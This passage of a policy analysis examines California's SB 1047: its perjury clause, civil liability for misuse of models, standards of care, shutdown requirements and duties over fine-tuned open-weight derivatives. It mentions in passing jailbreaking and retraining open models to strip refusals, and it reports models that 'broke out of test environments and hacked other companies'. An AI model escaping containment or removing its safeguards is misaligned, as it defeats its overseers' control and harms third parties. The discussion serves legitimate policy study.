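The same jury instruction contains a rule that better supports executives' fears, although a16z did not cite it. Under that rule, stating something as true without qualification, when one does not know whether it is true, is the same as stating something one knows to be false. An officer who certified without qualification that a model could not contribute to a catastrophe, while aware that the tests could not settle the question, might have been in trouble. The officer could have avoided this by writing down what the company had tested, what it had found and what it still did not know. This is roughly what the bill required, since it called for an assessment of risk and not a promise that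 there was none.

### The letters of July and August

Wiener answered both investment firms on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that his letter came a week after a16z published an open letter against the bill. Wiener called Y Combinator's statement "categorically false" and a scare tactic. He explained that perjury means lying intentionally, as on a tax return or driver's license application, and wrote that "Incorrect predictions about a model's performance are not perjury."

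He treated a16z's narrower statement differently, calling it "misleading" because only people who intentionally lied to the government would face criminal liability and because, in his view, the bill did not cover start-ups at all. The journalists Shakeel Hashim and Garrison Lovely made the same distinction in *Lies and deception*. They called Y Combinator's claim "flatly untrue" and accused a16z of leaving out the requirement of an intentional lie. This was a fair criticism of the sentence they quoted, though the introduction to the same interview had mentioned misrepresentation and perjury.

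In the 2 August reply from a16z (2024), its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, did not defend the claim that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. He conceded that Wiener was "generally correct that perjury requires purposeful conduct", but added that the precise standard was willfulness, which he defined as being willing to commit the act and knowing the relevant facts. That definition came from general jury instructions and made perjury sound easier to prove than it is, because the specific instruction on perjury also requires an intent to certify falsely.

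Ramaswamy defended the narrower statement as a plain reading of the bill, and he was right, since the text in print attached a criminal penalty to a developer's certification. He argued that the penalty would do harm even if prosecutors never misused it, because officers would have to judge which risks to include and how to describe them, and might face criminal liability "if they fail to include some dire consequence, regardless of likelihood". The phrase "regardless of likelihood" is an overstatement, since the passage he had just quoted from the bill covered only harms that the model might "reasonably" cause.

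His complaint about vagueness elsewhere in the letter was stronger. The officer also had to certify that the company had complied with the bill, and as the bill stood in July, compliance depended on a protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risks. The bill stated that this did not mean full or practical certainty, but it did not specify how much less would be enough. An officer could know every fact about the company's testing and still be unsure whether it had met the standard. Ramaswamy warned that vague laws may be unconstitutional, particularly when they carry criminal penalties.

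Wiener's comparison with tax returns does not fully answer this objection. A taxpayer mostly reports past events and can usually check them against records, whereas an AI company's officer would have been estimating the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe. Ramaswamy wrote that, to the firm's knowledge, no software developer had ever had to certify such risks to a government under penalty of perjury, even before putting a product on sale.

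### Whether sworn estimates would have deterred developers

The weaker claim is that the threat of prosecution would have changed how honest people behaved. Brookings cast doubt on this, saying that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and win convictions even less often because intent is so hard to prove. On this view, the penalty mostly reminds people to tell the truth.

Low conviction rates would not reassure every executive, because a criminal investigation is expensive and frightening even when it ends without charges. Brookings acknowledged a worry that an ambitious prosecutor might use the clause against developers. That worry is plausible. Only the Attorney General could have brought civil actions under SB 1047, but elected district attorneys prosecute most felonies in California, including perjury. After a disaster, the public would have pressed prosecutors to charge someone, and the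 certification would have identified a person they could consider charging.

The critics had little evidence about how much the risk of prison would deter developers. Ramaswamy wrote that it would "undoubtedly" chill them, but he cited no company that had held back a product because of a similar requirement. The newsletter From the New World quoted a Senate Appropriations Committee estimate that the bill's expansion of felony perjury could cost counties hundreds of thousands of dollars in incarceration. The estimate confirms that the legislature believed the clause would have real legal effect. It is not evidence that honest developers were in danger, because it would include the cost of jailing people who lie.

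Ramaswamy argued more persuasively that the clause would make the certifications less useful. Lawyers would tell officers to list every possible risk, and the state would have trouble finding the serious warnings among the boilerplate. He cited a study of financial reporting by Joost Impink and colleagues, who found that beyond a certain amount, more disclosure was associated with worse decisions by analysts. The study concerns the volume of disclosure rather than the penalty for false statements, and companies also pad their warnings to protect themselves from civil suits. But the rule about unqualified statements would have pushed officers toward such boilerplate, since hedging every sentence would have been safest.

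An officer could have hidden only so much this way, because both the April and final texts of the bill also required the annual filing to include the results of the developer's own testing. A long list of remote dangers would have made the filing tedious to read, but a company that had found a dangerous capability would still have had to report it.

Ramaswamy also argued that the certification would favor large companies, which already employ many lawyers, over start-ups that would have to hire them. The strength of this argument depends on whether start-ups would have had to file.

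The weaker claim is plausible but unproven. The clause would probably have led to more cautious wording and larger legal bills, and might have made some executives reluctant to sign. However, Brookings pointed out that intentionally lying about a safety protocol might deserve criminal punishment, given the size of the harms at issue.

### The removal of the clause

The sponsors announced on 15 August, thirteen days after a16z's reply, that the perjury clause would be removed. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Nathan Calvin said that the amended bill "imposes no new criminal liability". Developers would send "statements of compliance" to the Attorney General instead of sworn certifications to the Frontier Model Division. The California Legislature's list of versions dates the first amended text after the announcement to 19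 August.

The timing does not show that a16z caused the change. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) attributed the August revisions to industry feedback, most notably from the AI company Anthropic.

The enrolled bill still required a signed annual statement, but no longer under penalty of perjury, and it gave the Attorney General only civil remedies. Its official summary also omits the April version's warning that the bill would expand the crime of perjury and so impose costs on local government.

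Legislators also changed what the officer was signing. The July text required "the nature and magnitude" of possible critical harms, while the enrolled text required "an assessment of" their nature and magnitude, which makes it clearer that the officer was giving an opinion. The enrolled text also required a description of how the officer had verified compliance, including the materials reviewed and the tests relied on, so that an executive could not easily sign without checking compliance.

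Campus Technology reported that false statements to the authorities would now bring only civil penalties. This somewhat overstated the risk, because a developer that lied in its statement without endangering anyone might have faced no penalty under SB 1047 itself. But Calvin noted that existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency would still apply. Brookings suggested that the change might make little practical difference because perjury convictions are rare.

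The amendment resolved a16z's objection to criminal liability, but only part of its objection to boilerplate. A senior officer would still have had to sign estimates of catastrophic risk, and the company's lawyers would have had reason to hedge them.

California legislators addressed honest mistakes directly in SB 53, their 2025 bill on the same subject. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments to SB 53 exempted a developer's good-faith statements from its ban on false or misleading statements if they were reasonable under the circumstances. SB 1047 had protected good-faith errors only in the safety determination and the exemption that replaced it. After that exemption was removed, developers worried about the annual certification had to rely on general perjury law, which protected them but which few of them would have had reason to read.

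## Liability for what other people do with a model

Civil liability worried the bill's opponents more than the perjury clause did. Only people who lied risked perjury charges, but an honest developer might have to pay for a crime that a stranger committed with its model. The Chamber of Progress complained that developers would have to vouch for the conduct of "any user of any app built using that model".

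### The wrongdoer and the toolmaker

Free-market critics hold that the person who misuses a tool, not its maker, should be liable for the harm. In its August letter to Wiener, a16z pointed out that federal law already made it a crime to create a weapon of mass destruction or carry out a large cyberattack. The firm wanted legislators to penalize that conduct rather than regulate the technology.

Ball called a similar approach "conduct-based regulation" in *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (2024), a Lawfare podcast with the law professors Alan Rozenshtein and Kevin Frazier. He would start with the laws that already govern people's conduct and add to them only when a gap shows up in practice. His example was malicious deepfakes, which existing law covers in some states but not others.

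One argument against holding toolmakers liable is that a criminal knows about the planned crime and can decide against it, while the maker of a general-purpose tool usually cannot tell the criminal from its other customers. If the maker has to pay anyway, it will raise the price for all of them or withhold the tool.

An economic reply is that a company has too little reason to make a risky product safer if it collects the revenue while strangers bear the losses. Liability makes the company bear those losses. Suing only the wrongdoer would often leave them with the victims, since a terrorist group, for example, could not compensate a city.

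The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argued in a Lawfare article about an early version of SB 1047 that AI safety is an unsolved technical problem, so developers should bear whatever risk of harm remains after they take the listed precautions. He wanted a stricter bill on this point because the early version shielded a developer that had reasonably but wrongly concluded that its model lacked dangerous capabilities.

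In the 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan points out that risky activities also benefit people who never pay for them. A developer that must pay for all the harm its model causes, but collects only part of the benefit, may hold back a model that would have done more good than harm. This is one of his reasons for preferring negligence, which makes a company pay only if it was careless, to strict liability, which makes it pay however careful it was.

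In its letter of 23 July to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) agreed that makers of ordinary tools should not be liable for their misuse. If a terrorist used a laptop to plan an attack, it wrote, courts would rightly not hold the manufacturer liable, because the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent such misuse. But it argued that AI developers can in principle train a system to refuse to help, so they have a duty to investigate potentially catastrophic uses of their models and take reasonable steps to prevent them.

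That distinction holds only to the extent that the training works. Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional in August that users could "jailbreak" nearly every model then available, meaning that they could use prompts to get around its refusals. They can also retrain an open-weight model to remove its refusals. The less a developer can do to make refusals last, the more its position resembles the laptop maker's.

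### What California law already allowed

In his July letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener reminded the two firms that anyone harmed by a model of any size could already sue its developer. In a 2025 analysis of a later bill, the California Senate Judiciary Committee restated the general rule that people and companies are liable for what they do deliberately and for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care.

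To win a negligence case, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and caused an injury by doing so. Duty and causation are the hard parts to prove when a criminal has used the product. A developer can argue that it owed no duty to a stranger attacked by someone else, or that the crime was the real cause of the injury. The outcome depends largely on whether the developer could have foreseen the crime.

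Wiener was right that developers could be sued, but neither side could predict how such a case would end. Ramakrishnan writes that courts began deciding the first major batch of injury suits over general-purpose models only in the last few years. Several of the best-known cases concern suicides that families blame on chatbots, so they are a poor guide to a case in which one user deliberately attacks thousands of strangers.

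In its August letter, a16z argued that existing liability was narrower than Wiener suggested. Most software comes with a contract between the developer and the user, and California courts often refuse negligence claims for "pure economic loss" where a contract governs the relationship. Pure economic loss means losing money without injury to a person or damage to property. The firm cited *Sheen v. Wells Fargo*, a 2022 California Supreme Court decision in a homeowner's dispute with a bank over his loans.

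The rule limits many lawsuits about faulty software, but it matters little for the worst harms SB 1047 covers. People poisoned by a chemical weapon have suffered physical injury, and most of them would have no contract with the developer. The firm's point is stronger for a cyberattack that shuts down a payment network and costs businesses $500 million without physically damaging anything. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law leaves a gap here. He wants courts to let people recover for economic or emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would.

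### The standard of care in the final bill

Frazier said on the podcast that the August change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" brought the bill much closer to a traditional liability regime. The new wording directed courts to look at the developer's conduct, whereas the old wording could suggest that the developer had promised a result.

Critics doubted that the familiar standard would work for an unfamiliar danger. In an article for the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2024), in *California’s SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape*, used the Learned Hand formula, a classic test of negligence named after an American judge. Under this formula, a company is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is smaller than the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L:

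B < P × L

Rinehart quoted a blog commenter who put the loss from an AI catastrophe at $100 trillion, roughly the value of the world economy, and its probability at 10 per cent. A developer would have to take any precaution costing less than $10 trillion on those figures. The commenter conceded that no such case would reach court, since nobody would be left to sue, and Rinehart called the result absurd.

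The calculation treats one precaution by one company as if it would remove the entire danger. The formula should count only how much the precaution reduces the risk. If a test lowers the chance of a $500 million loss by one percentage point, reasonable care requires the test only if it costs less than $5 million. The burden also includes any performance lost to safeguards, which answers Ball's complaint that the bill ignored that loss.

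Part of the objection still holds after the correction. Reducing the chance of a $100 trillion loss by one in a million would still justify spending $100 million on a precaution, as much as it costs to train the smallest covered model. When the possible loss is that large, whether a precaution is worth its cost depends on tiny probabilities that nobody can measure.

The bill also left "materially enabled" undefined. On the podcast, Ball called this an underrated problem, and Frazier recalled that Wiener had insisted in an earlier interview that the bill's language was clear. Courts would have had to decide the many cases between a model writing an entire attack plan, which presumably meets the standard, and a model correcting the plan's spelling, which presumably does not.

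The exclusion for information an ordinary person could find elsewhere had a similar gap. An ordinary person can download a virology paper but may not understand it. If a model explained the paper step by step, a court would have had to decide whether the explanation counted as information the public could already get.

### Enforcement and penalties

Only the Attorney General could have sued under the version of SB 1047 that the Legislature passed. Private victims could still have sued for negligence, because the bill's duties added to those in existing law. A breach of the bill might also have helped their case, since California courts may presume negligence when a defendant breaks a safety law and causes the kind of injury it was meant to prevent.

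For a model trained with $100 million of compute, the limits of 10 and 30 per cent came to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for any later one, so a developer with two violations could have owed up to $40 million. Spending another $150 million on staff and data would not have raised the limits, because the bill counted only computing power, at its market price when training took place.

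A $10 million penalty is 2 per cent of the smallest amount of damage the bill treated as catastrophic, so penalties alone would not have made a developer bear the losses it caused. Monetary damages could have come closer, though the bill did not specify whose losses the Attorney General could recover. A court could also have awarded punitive damages under the state's general rule, which requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud.

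Data-centre operators that failed to check their customers faced much smaller penalties of up to $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for a later one, and $10 million in total for related violations. Auditors faced the same penalties if they intentionally or recklessly broke the rules that applied to them.

The bill would also have voided any contract term that waived liability for violating the bill, or that shifted this liability to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products. For example, a developer could not have required its customers to reimburse it for penalties. If a company had structured itself to escape liability, a court could have held its affiliates jointly responsible.

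Ball objected that broad liability waivers had been essential to the success of open-source software. The bill would have voided such waivers only for violations of its own rules, so a programmer who released free code that crashed someone's computer could still have relied on the disclaimer in the licence.

### A phishing email and a malicious retraining

Two examples from the critics show how the rules would have worked. For a developer to owe a penalty, the state would have had to establish three things:

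1. The bill applied to the model, and the defendant was the developer responsible for it.
2. The developer broke one of its duties, for instance by failing to take reasonable care against an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
3. That violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety.

Ball used his wastewater example again in his April 2024 message to Marginal Revolution, asking whether a phishing email written with GPT-4 would count. "Under this bill, quite possibly so," he answered. The example fails because GPT-4's compute was only about a fifth of the bill's threshold, going by Rinehart's figure of 2.1 × 10^25 operations. The April text also covered models expected to perform as well as those above the threshold, but GPT-4 was not obviously one of them.

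If the hacker had used a later model large enough to be covered, the case would probably have failed at the second step. The email would not have met the final text's definition of a cyberattack harm, and even under the open-ended category, it would be hard to call a developer careless for letting its model write ordinary business emails.

The answer changes if the model carries out the attack itself. If it acts as an agent that chooses the plant, sends the emails, collects the passwords and shuts down the pumps, it has conducted a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. A developer that released the model without testing for this ability would have had trouble showing reasonable care.

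The R Street Institute gave the example of a criminal training an "otherwise innocuous" open-source model to spread malware, and warned that the model's original creators could be held liable and fined up to 30 per cent of its development cost. The bill would have applied only if the original model was large enough to be covered. In that case, its developer could have remained responsible after the release, unless the criminal had spent enough on retraining to become the developer of a new covered model.

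The outcome in this case depends on the second step, because a developer's tests had to account for later modifications. Suppose a company had tried retraining its own model to attack infrastructure, found that this made the model only slightly more dangerous, and recorded the result. It would have had a good defence even if the criminal later succeeded, whereas a company that had never run such a test would have been in a weak position. Malware that steals credit card numbers on a modest scale would not have mattered at this step, because the duty concerned catastrophes.

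At the third step, the state would have had to show that the developer's failure caused the damage. If the criminal could have done the same thing with another available model, the developer could have argued that its carelessness made no difference. If the state succeeded, the maximum penalty for a first violation was 10 per cent of the compute cost, not the 30 per cent of development cost that R Street gave.

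R Street was right that a developer might be held liable for a stranger's crime, but it omitted the role of the developer's own carelessness. It wrote before the August amendments, when the standard was still reasonable assurance and a careful developer faced somewhat more risk.

### New liability, and suits without a catastrophe

When a16z said that SB 1047 created new civil liability, Wiener answered that the bill's liability was "profoundly smaller and more narrow" than existing liability. He was right about its scope, since existing law lets any victim sue any developer, while the bill would have let one official sue a handful of companies. But a16z had the better argument about whether the liability was new, because the bill would have added to existing law without replacing any of it. Under existing law, a company could not owe the state a percentage of its compute costs or be sued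 over an inadequate safety protocol that had injured nobody.

Wiener also wrote that the Attorney General could sue "if and only if" a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe then occurred. But three weeks later, Anthropic warned that the state could seek large penalties "even if no actual harm has occurred".

The August amendments brought the bill closer to Wiener's description, but the description was still inaccurate. Suppose a developer neglects the required security, a thief copies its model and uses it to disable a hospital's computers, and one patient dies. The state could have sought a penalty because the violation caused a death, even though one death is not mass casualties. An imminent threat to public safety would have been enough even if everyone survived.

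Injunctions did not require even an imminent threat, so the Attorney General could have asked a court to order a company to write a missing protocol. On the podcast, Rozenshtein summarized the bill as a kind of negligence law that the government could enforce without any specific harm, and Frazier called this a fair reading. That summary is correct for injunctions but too broad for the penalties on developers. Some supporters described the penalties too narrowly. Zvi Mowshowitz's guide linked fines to violations that cause or materially enable a critical harm, though lesser harm would have been enough.

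### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

In its July letter, Anthropic proposed turning the bill from a set of rules into a system of deterrence. Developers would have to publish a safety plan, but the state would not decide what went into it. If a defect in the plan materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if someone else had committed the attack.

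The company argued from its own experience that regulators did not know enough to write the rules. Its leaders had spent months drafting its safety policy, and their first attempt to apply it to a product launch exposed many ambiguities. Under the deterrence model, companies would be free to experiment, and those that doubted the danger could choose not to spend money on it "at their own peril". Free-market critics had reason to like this model because it relied on incentives and required no new agency. Ball called the letter sensible and hoped for a compromise.

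| Anthropic's request on liability | Enrolled text |
|---|---|
| No suits before harm, except over missing, ignored or misrepresented safety plans or an imminent catastrophe | Penalties on developers only after harm or during an imminent threat; injunctions for any violation |
| Quality of the safety plan as a factor in judging reasonable care | One of four factors, none conclusive |
| Freedom for companies to decide what their plans contain | A detailed list of required contents |
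| No open-ended category of critical harm | Category kept |
| Exclusion for authorized military and intelligence operations | An exception only for conflicts with federal contracts |
| Secure storage of a dangerous model's weights in place of deletion | No mention of either; any relief the court deemed appropriate |
| 15 days to report a safety incident | 72 hours |

Anthropic also got the perjury clause and the Frontier Model Division removed. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the result as halfway between its own version and the original bill. It still considered the power to seek injunctions before any harm occurred "a vector for overreach". It also worried about the audits, because auditors would have had to judge whether a company had taken reasonable care, and a state agency would have set binding rules for how they did so.

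Ramakrishnan warns against relying on deterrence alone. Liability gives developers a reason not to look for dangers or disclose them, since a record of a known risk can be used against them in court, yet society depends on these same companies to discover those dangers. He concludes that government or neutral outside experts must check their work in advance. His argument supports the tests and audits that Anthropic wanted to loosen, and it weakens the view that existing injury law is enough.

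### Strict liability in effect

The amended bill disappointed Ball. He had understood Anthropic's proposal to mean that a developer's safety plan would largely determine its liability, so a company whose plan was as good as its competitors' would be fairly safe. In the enrolled text, the plan was only one of the things a court would weigh. Ball feared that the result would be "in essence, strict liability", especially for developers of open models.

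SB 1047 would not have imposed strict liability, under which the state would need to prove only that the model caused the harm. The state would also have had to prove that the developer had violated the law, and the developer could have defended itself with its test records and a comparison with other companies' protocols.

Ball's prediction about courts, however, is harder to dismiss. After thousands of deaths, a jury might struggle to believe that the developer had been careful enough. The jury would have no established practice to measure the company against, and a test that nobody had thought of beforehand might look obvious afterward. The developer of an open model would find it hardest to defend itself, because it could not have monitored the attacker or withdrawn the model.

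By October, Ball sounded less worried. He said on the podcast that the comparison with other companies' safety plans helped clarify what reasonable care meant, and that publishing those plans was a good idea for the industry. He still thought nobody could know in practice what reasonable care required for rapidly advancing models.

### Liability in the proposals of 2026

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a later California law, in 2025 partly because it relied on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Another California bill that year would have reduced developers' exposure to liability by creating what the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis described as an "immunity shield".

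Members of Congress later revived the idea of AI liability, with less focus on misuse. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the proposed SAFE AI Act, which would create civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models and let states adopt stronger protections. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the discussion draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. In October, Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan was circulating another draft, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue when AI agents cause harm.

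These proposals respond to models that have broken out of test environments and hacked other companies. The toolmaker principle gives a developer less protection in such cases, because no human criminal used the model to attack the victim. Existing law may not cover them either. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) noted in August that no court had yet decided how to measure intent under the main federal anti-hacking law when an AI system rather than a person causes an intrusion. The firm thought a plaintiff might argue that a company was reckless if it directed a highly capable model to exploit software flaws with the model's safeguards off and some internet access.

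TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported that Anthropic had proposed, in a confidential draft, that the government could block a model before any harm occurs only if the model threatened more than $1 billion of damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The damage figure is twice the one in SB 1047.

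## The shutdown requirement and open-weight models

Besides liability, open-weight developers worried about SB 1047's requirement that they be able to shut their models down, which they cannot do when a model runs on other people's computers. Opponents called this requirement a "kill switch", and some thought it would end powerful open models.

### Why nobody can recall downloaded weights

A company that offers a closed model keeps the weights on servers it owns or rents. Customers send requests over the internet and get answers. The company can therefore block a customer, add a filter or shut the model down.

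An open-weight developer publishes the weights as a file that anyone can download, copy, pass on and run on a machine with no connection to the developer. Removing the file from the developer's website does not affect those copies. The developer could withdraw the licence, but a terrorist would ignore that. A shutdown switch inside the file would not help much either, because weights are only numbers and the user chooses the software that runs them. The user could delete any instruction to check with the developer first.

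Safeguards have a similar weakness because users can remove them from an open model. Developers usually use extra training, which adjusts the weights, to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. Someone with the weights can train the model a little more, on examples in which it complies, until it stops refusing. Companies with closed models also run separate programs that screen requests and answers, but a person running an open model can leave these out.

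Openness can also help with safety. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) notes that anyone can study an open model, including independent experts, who cannot examine the inner workings of closed ones.

### The objections

Fei-Fei Li, whose reported start-up may have given her a stake in the outcome, objected to the shutdown requirement in an August 2024 article for *Fortune*. She argued that programmers would hesitate to build on a downloaded model if they feared someone might delete it. The AI Alliance thought the bill's requirements were impossible to meet.

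Jeremy Howard of Answer.AI distinguished between releasing a model and deploying it. He argued that a file of weights does nothing until someone builds it into a working system, so lawmakers should regulate the people who deploy models rather than the release of weights. In his view, a rule about release would most burden open developers, who publish their work without knowing what others will do with it.

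The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber 2024) reported in April that it had told legislators that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models and might be liable for uses they could not control. R Street Institute added that the state could use that capability, "in its sole discretion", to shut down a model and any derivatives. In its August letter, a16z argued that hackers could exploit a kill switch as easily as regulators could, much like a backdoor in encryption.

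### Four definitions of a full shutdown

Whether the duty covered downloaded copies depended on the definition of "full shutdown", which legislators rewrote several times.

| Text (2024) | What the developer had to be able to stop | A stranger's downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | A covered model, with all copies and derivatives, on any device in the custody, control or possession of "a person" | Arguably included |
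| 5 June | The same, but only on devices held by the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster, with an exception for some licences | Excluded under a standard open licence |
| 3 July | Any of: training; a covered model; derivatives controlled by a developer | Disputed |
| Enrolled | All of: training; a covered model controlled by a developer; derivatives controlled by a developer | Excluded |

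The problem in the bill as introduced was the phrase "a person", which could mean anyone. A cautious developer might have concluded that it had to be able to shut down every copy of its model in the world. CalChamber's April complaint was therefore reasonable, although the shutdown duty ended once a model had a positive safety determination.

Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported that Wiener had promised changes to satisfy open-source developers. The bill's 5 June text replaced "a person" with the original developer and cluster operators. It also excluded models offered under a licence that was neither granted at the licensor's discretion nor negotiated separately by the parties. Open licences generally qualify because they offer everyone the same terms. The Chamber still found the exception hard to interpret and "altogether insufficient".

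The Assembly privacy committee then replaced the definition with the three-part list that was still in the bill in July. Its staff explained that a developer could now build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trained or ran a model, rather than the model itself. They wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy", because downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

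### Whether the July text covered models outside the developer's control

Wiener told the two investment firms on 1 July that the duty applied only to models within the developer's control. a16z replied that this was "not accurate". The bill's list mentioned control only in the item about derivatives, so a16z concluded that the duty applied to all covered models, "whether in the control of the developer or not".

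This is a respectable way to read a statute, because courts often assume that lawmakers who put a condition in one item of a list and leave it out of another did so on purpose. In its summary of the bill, the European Audiovisual Observatory also listed "a covered model" without mentioning control.

However, the bill counted an unmodified copy of a covered model as a derivative, so the condition about control applied to copies that strangers downloaded. The item a16z relied on would mostly have meant the original model, which the developer would normally still have. The committee's explanation supports this reading, and a16z's own letter listed legislative history among the aids courts use to interpret ambiguous laws. A very literal reading could even have helped developers, since the list required them to be able to stop "any" of its items, not all of them.

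Wiener was therefore probably right about the July text, but he overstated how clear it was. He wrote in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that recent amendments had made the limit "crystal clear". He also believed that the bill had never required developers to be able to shut down derivatives they no longer controlled, which is hard to reconcile with the February wording.

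Wiener repeated his position on 11 August to Zoe Lofgren, who had made a similar criticism. He wrote in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that a developer had no shutdown duty once a model was out of its possession, "for example, after it has been open-sourced". This was slightly inaccurate, because a company that publishes its weights still has them. The company would have had to be able to shut down its own copies, but not anyone else's.

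Legislators settled the dispute later that month by adding "controlled by a developer" to the item about covered models. After that, the text gave no basis for the claim that developers of open models had to build a remote switch into downloaded models.

The comparison with encryption backdoors also assumed that the switch would be code inside the model. A company can stop a model on its own servers without such code, and the bill left the method to the developer. Hackers might still attack the company's shutdown system, but that would put the company's service at risk, not other people's copies of the model.

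### Who could order a shutdown

Under SB 1047, the developer, not the state, would have operated the shutdown mechanism. The developer would have had to describe in its safety protocol when it would shut a model down, but it could have set those conditions itself.

R Street wrote that the Frontier Model Division could use the shutdown switch at its sole discretion, but no version of the bill gave the division that power. The division could advise the Attorney General about violations, and the Attorney General could then sue. Under the July text, a court could order a developer to modify, shut down or delete a covered model, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024). Another law firm, Orrick (2024), wrote that these remedies were available "in special cases". The June amendments had allowed them only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

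The provision closest to R Street's claim concerned emergencies. It would have required the division to issue guidance on which AI incidents were likely to justify a state of emergency and what the governor could order after declaring one. But the introduced text specified that this guidance would not change the governor's powers.

The enrolled text no longer mentioned shutdown orders, though a judge could still have issued one as an injunction or other appropriate relief. A start-up that built its product on a closed model could then have lost access overnight, as a16z warned. The bill required developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, but it did not similarly protect ordinary business customers. Users of open models would have been better off in this respect, because a court order against the developer would not have stopped their copies.

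### The separate duty on cloud companies

An open-weight user could still have lost access to rented computers. SB 1047 gave operators of large computing clusters their own shutdown duty, and this duty changed between versions as well:

- The February text required operators to be able to carry out a full shutdown "in the event of an emergency".
- The June amendments covered resources that a customer was using to train a covered model.
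- The July text, in Foley & Lardner's summary, covered resources used "to train or operate customer models".
- The enrolled text covered resources used to train or operate models "under the customer's control".

The final duty applied once a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. The operator then had to be able to shut down any model the customer was running on its machines, including another company's open-weight model. This gave some basis to Li's fear of losing a downloaded model, although the customer would have lost access only to the rented machines and could have moved the weights to other hardware.

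Few users of open models would have reached that level of computing, and cloud companies can already cut off their customers. The enrolled text required operators to be able to do this but did not specify when they had to. The duty would not have applied to a programmer running a model on an office computer.

### The original developer's duty over modified copies

The rest of the bill posed a harder problem for developers of open-weight models. Several duties in the enrolled text applied only to copies a developer controlled, but others extended beyond them.

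| Duty | Extends to derivatives outside the developer's control? |
|---|---|
| Protect against theft and unsafe modification | No |
| Be able to carry out a full shutdown | No |
| Report safety incidents | No |
| Test whether derivatives pose an unreasonable risk | Yes |
| Take reasonable care to add safeguards before release | Yes |
| Make harmful actions traceable | Yes, as far as reasonably possible |
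| Withhold a model if it or a derivative poses an unreasonable risk | Yes |

A developer therefore had to consider before release how others might modify its model. The newsletter From the New World accused the bill of going "out of its way to target open source" through this standard. That goes too far, since the same duties applied to closed models, but open developers cannot control who fine-tunes their models or inspect the results, as closed developers can.

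The bill had to define how much someone else could change a model before the original developer stopped being responsible for it. Under the February text, the developer remained responsible unless the result was an entirely independent model. The 5 June text ended that responsibility if fine-tuning used more than 25 per cent of the original training compute. Two weeks later, the Assembly privacy committee replaced this with a fixed figure of 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the amount that made a new model subject to the bill.

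The committee's staff doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety against that much retraining. According to leaked specifications that staff cited but warned might not be entirely reliable, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. But OpenAI told its customers that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which staff put at roughly 200,000 tokens.

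The fine-tuning data in this comparison is about one part in 65 million of the training data. Compute rises roughly in line with the number of tokens, so if 13 trillion tokens cost $100 million to process, 200,000 would cost about $1.50. A real project would cost more, and changing a model's behaviour is much less than giving it a new ability to build weapons. But because fine-tuning can take so little compute, a large compute threshold was a poor guide to when a safe model might become unsafe. Staff acknowledged "a clear disconnect", and the committee gave the Frontier Model Division power to revise the threshold from 2027.

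In August, a16z argued that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. This was wrong, because someone who made a small change did not meet the definition of a developer. The duties stayed with the company that had trained the original model, which helped small firms that adapted open models but hurt the companies that supplied them.

### The $10 million gap in the final definition

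The August amendments added a minimum cost to the definition of a derivative. Under the enrolled text, a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative if the fine-tuning took no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the definition oddly excluded every copy whose fine-tuning cost less.

If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then 10^25 cost $10 million and 3 × 10^25 cost $30 million. At those prices, the original developer would have been responsible for fine-tuned copies that cost between $10 million and $30 million, but not for the cheap ones that almost any criminal could afford, even though the committee's staff had described the danger in June as cheap fine-tuning.

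A court might have rejected the literal reading for several reasons:

- A copy combined with other software also counted as a derivative, and this category had no cost floor. Most people who run a fine-tuned model combine it with other software.
- The developer's tests had to take account of "post-training modifications", which included any fine-tuning and any removal of safeguards, however cheap.
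- The original model might itself have "materially enabled" a harm that someone caused with a cheap fine-tune of it.

One argument for the literal reading is that legislators wrote the $10 million figure into the definition, and courts try to give every phrase in a law some effect. A developer of an open-weight model could also have argued that a fine-tuned model is no longer a "copy" under the category for combined software.

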